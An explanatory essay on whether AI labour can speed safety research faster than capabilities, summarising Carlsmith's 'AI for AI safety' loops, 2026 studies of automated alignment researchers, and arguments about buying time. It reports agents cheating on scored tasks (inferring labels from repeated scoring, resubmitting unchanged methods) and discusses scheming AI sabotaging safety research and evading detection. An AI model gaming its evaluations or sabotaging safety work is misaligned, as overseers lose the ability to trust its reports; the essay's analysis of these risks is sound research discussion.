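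To change the order of the dates, people have to use AI labour unequally:

| Effect of AI labour | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Safety ready | Leader too early by | Rival too early by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 24 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Everything twice as fast | 9 | 12 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Capabilities twice as fast, safety three times | 9 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only safety twice as fast | 18 | 24 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |
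| Safety and the rival's capabilities twice as fast | 18 | 12 | 13.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the leader uses its AI labour only for safety, while the rival uses its AI labour only for capabilities. The methods are ready well before the leader needs them, but the rival reaches dangerous capability 6 months before the leader does. A developer that wants to use AI labour this way needs either a rival that does the same or a way to delay its rival.

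A leader with much better models than its rival is in a stronger position. If the leader's capabilities and safety work ran twice as fast and the rival's pace didn't change, the leader's capabilities date would be month 9 and the rival's month 24, and the safety methods would be ready in month 13.5. The leader could wait for the methods and still be 10.5 months ahead. This plan would fail if the rival stole or copied the models doing the work.

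### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith calls the unequal use of AI labour "AI for AI safety" and describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, developers improve alignment, risk evaluation and restraint using AI they can already run safely. They can then safely use more capable AI, which does more of this work.

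The safety loop can outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. Restraint gives researchers more time, but holding back the frontier also holds back the AI that does safety research.

Carlsmith mainly worries that AI might take over capabilities research while alignment research still depends on people. In the example, if AI made capabilities work four times as fast but didn't speed up safety work, the leader would arrive at month 4.5 with a sixth of the safety work finished. He expects disaster in such a case if alignment is fairly hard and there isn't a great deal of restraint.

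One commenter asked whose safety and whose capabilities the essay was about, since humanity's survival depends on every developer. Carlsmith replied that he had chosen a simple model and had mentioned this complication elsewhere. The complication is serious for anyone trying to buy time, because a rival may not adopt what the leader's safety loop produces.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith would like developers to slow down in a *sweet spot*, where AI is capable enough to transform safety work but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If they slow down earlier, AI can do less with the extra time, and if they slow down later, people depend on the AI choosing not to take over. Better precautions widen the sweet spot, and AI labour can help develop them.

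The best time to use AI labour may differ by task. For instance, AI might be able to help with negotiations before it can do much alignment research. It would then make sense to use AI labour first to arrange a delay, and then for alignment research during the delay.

There may be no sweet spot in which AI can transform safety work but cannot overpower people. If there is one, it may be too short. A sweet spot that covers six months of progress at the speed of human researchers would last about six weeks if AI made progress four times as fast. Developers may also fail to get useful safety work out of AI that is capable of it.

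That failure could happen because people can't tell good safety research from bad. An AI that wants power could also sabotage safety research while doing capabilities research properly. Carlsmith also raises the more ordinary worries that AI may become good at capabilities research much earlier than at safety research, and that companies may not give safety enough of the labour.

### What automated researchers have done

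*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research by themselves. The agents worked on a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A small, weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. Researchers then try to train a stronger model on those labels to perform as well as it would if they had all been correct.

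They measure success by the share of the performance gap they recover:

share recovered = (strong model's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the best score was 80%, a model that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4%.

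Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. Each copy started from a different vague suggestion, devised and ran its own experiments, and shared its findings with the others. Together they worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

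The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They were free to invent methods, while the researchers tuned published ones. They could also have their answers scored as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test itself. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time and using the score to work out the correct labels for the examples they were least sure of. Nobody on the team had predicted the ways the agents cheated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

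The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened coding performance. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues, in their fuller account, identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test. The team tested only this method and suspects that its trial was too simple.

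### From small models to a frontier model

By August, automated researchers were working on alignment failures that users encounter in practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, made-up claims and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each problem, five agents invented ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the team rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

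The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on tests they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, the team had asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, however, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero, so the human baseline was easy to beat. The agents' cost advantage is harder to dispute, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

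The same study included an early test on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That set contained only about 2,400 examples, while published training recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands or more.

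This is much stronger evidence than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4, because a weaker model did useful alignment work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on that same audit, which covered only the ten known failures. The team did not test whether the improvement would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The team also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts it monitored. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Agents seriously trying to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

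Neither study measured how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capabilities research, which is what matters for the three dates. Chen and colleagues suspect that safety may improve more slowly. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. But more serious failures may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to find them and check a fix.

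### Work that no benchmark can score

Somebody eventually has to judge whether the next model is safe enough to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that this judgement is harder to automate than improving a score. It warns that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them was *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal.

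A developer can test directly whether a model has become better at mathematics, but can't safely test whether it would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. Safety researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from the results. A mistake in a safety assessment may go unnoticed until the dangerous model is in use, whereas capabilities researchers usually discover a mistake in their next experiment.

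People misjudge such evidence too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. When training rewards AI for convincing human reviewers, the errors that remain are the ones those reviewers are least likely to notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

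Combining results can also mislead, because the results may share flaws. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw that defeats them all, the chance that all five miss it is at least 5%, more than 150 times as high. Research by copies of the same AI is especially likely to contain shared flaws, because the copies have the same weights and training. More AI research could therefore increase people's confidence much more than it should.

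Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because developers don't need to automate all alignment research at once. Much of it is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. AI could do a huge amount of this work first, including experiments on how to supervise AI in areas where people judge badly. The goal would be an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the top human experts. That should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could then help with the rest.

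Companies also have commercial reasons to solve part of this problem, since they want AI to do work in business and medicine that is hard to check. But the solutions may come after AI has automated capabilities research. The results from April and August don't settle the disagreement, because the agents in both studies had a score to improve.

### Can AI labour buy the time?

If people need more time to check AI's safety research, they could use AI labour to buy that time. Carlsmith thinks this is harder than using AI labour for alignment, because restraint is "an especially political problem". AI can draft treaties quickly, but governments still have to want them. An AI adviser that helped leaders understand the danger might change what they want, though they would need to trust it.

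AI labour could help more with the practical obstacles. Carlsmith describes one that affects any treaty allowing development to continue in steps. Before approving a country's next step, an international body would have to examine the methods behind it, and its inspectors might pass those methods to a rival government. AI inspectors might help, for instance by examining a system and reporting only whether it met the agreed standard. Both countries would have to be confident that the AI was not secretly working for the other side, so even this use of AI labour depends on progress in alignment.

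It is also hard to verify that nobody is working on more efficient training methods, because such research doesn't need a conspicuous new data centre. AI could make much closer monitoring possible, but Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require very frightening in itself.

Greenblatt has plans for different levels of political will, with time for safety work ranging from ten years to almost none. He has argued for using huge amounts of AI labour to buy time. He thinks much of the danger comes from AI far smarter than people, so he would stop development once AI can replace top human experts, make that AI trustworthy enough to rely on, and give it at least three years to work out what to do next. Its work could include more alignment research or finding ways to extend the delay.

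In his view, AI labour can help obtain those years by making governments more willing to accept the sacrifices a delay requires, and by reducing those sacrifices. Convincing demonstrations of danger would make governments more willing. To reduce the sacrifices, he suggests better satellite tracking of data centres, better ways to verify agreements, and benefits for countries that cooperate. AI could do much of that technical work even if Carlsmith is right about the politics.

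Lowering the cost of monitoring could matter a great deal. In Gan's game between two countries, halving it kept cooperation going about 13 months longer. Some of that gain would disappear if cheaters also used AI to hide their projects.

Buying time is the more natural use of AI labour for people who think AI can't safely help with alignment until humans have largely solved it. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment themselves. AI labour might speed this up by helping scientists copy a human brain into a computer. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain copying, so there is plenty of room for more effort. But he expects it to take longer than building good automated alignment researchers, because it depends on slow biological experiments.

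### Dividing the labour

How much AI labour should go to buying time depends largely on how much of the safety work AI can do. In the worked example, suppose AI doubles the speed of capabilities work, so the leader arrives at month 9. AI also does part of the 27 months of safety work ten times as fast. The rest takes as long as before because it needs human judgement or slow experiments, and the two parts can't overlap.

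| Share of safety work AI can speed up | Safety ready | Delay the leader needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 20.9 | 11.9 months |
| 50% | 14.9 | 5.9 months |
| 75% | 8.8 | None |
| 90% | 5.1 | None |

When AI can speed up only 50% of the work, faster AI doesn't help much. Doing that half 20 times as fast instead of 10 times would save only about three weeks, because the other half takes up nearly all the remaining time. The extra AI labour would be better used to arrange a delay or to make the slow half faster to check.

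At 75%, the leader no longer needs a delay, provided AI labour is used for safety on that scale. But developers don't know the share in advance, and the successes so far come from work that is easiest to score. If they assume 75% and the true figure is 50%, they will find out with almost six months of safety work left and no agreement in place.

They can guard against that by putting some AI labour into verification tools early. Engineers have to test and install the tools, and governments have to agree to use them, so the tools are of little use if they are finished in the same month the danger arrives. But safety research can use AI labour up to that month and throughout any delay that follows.
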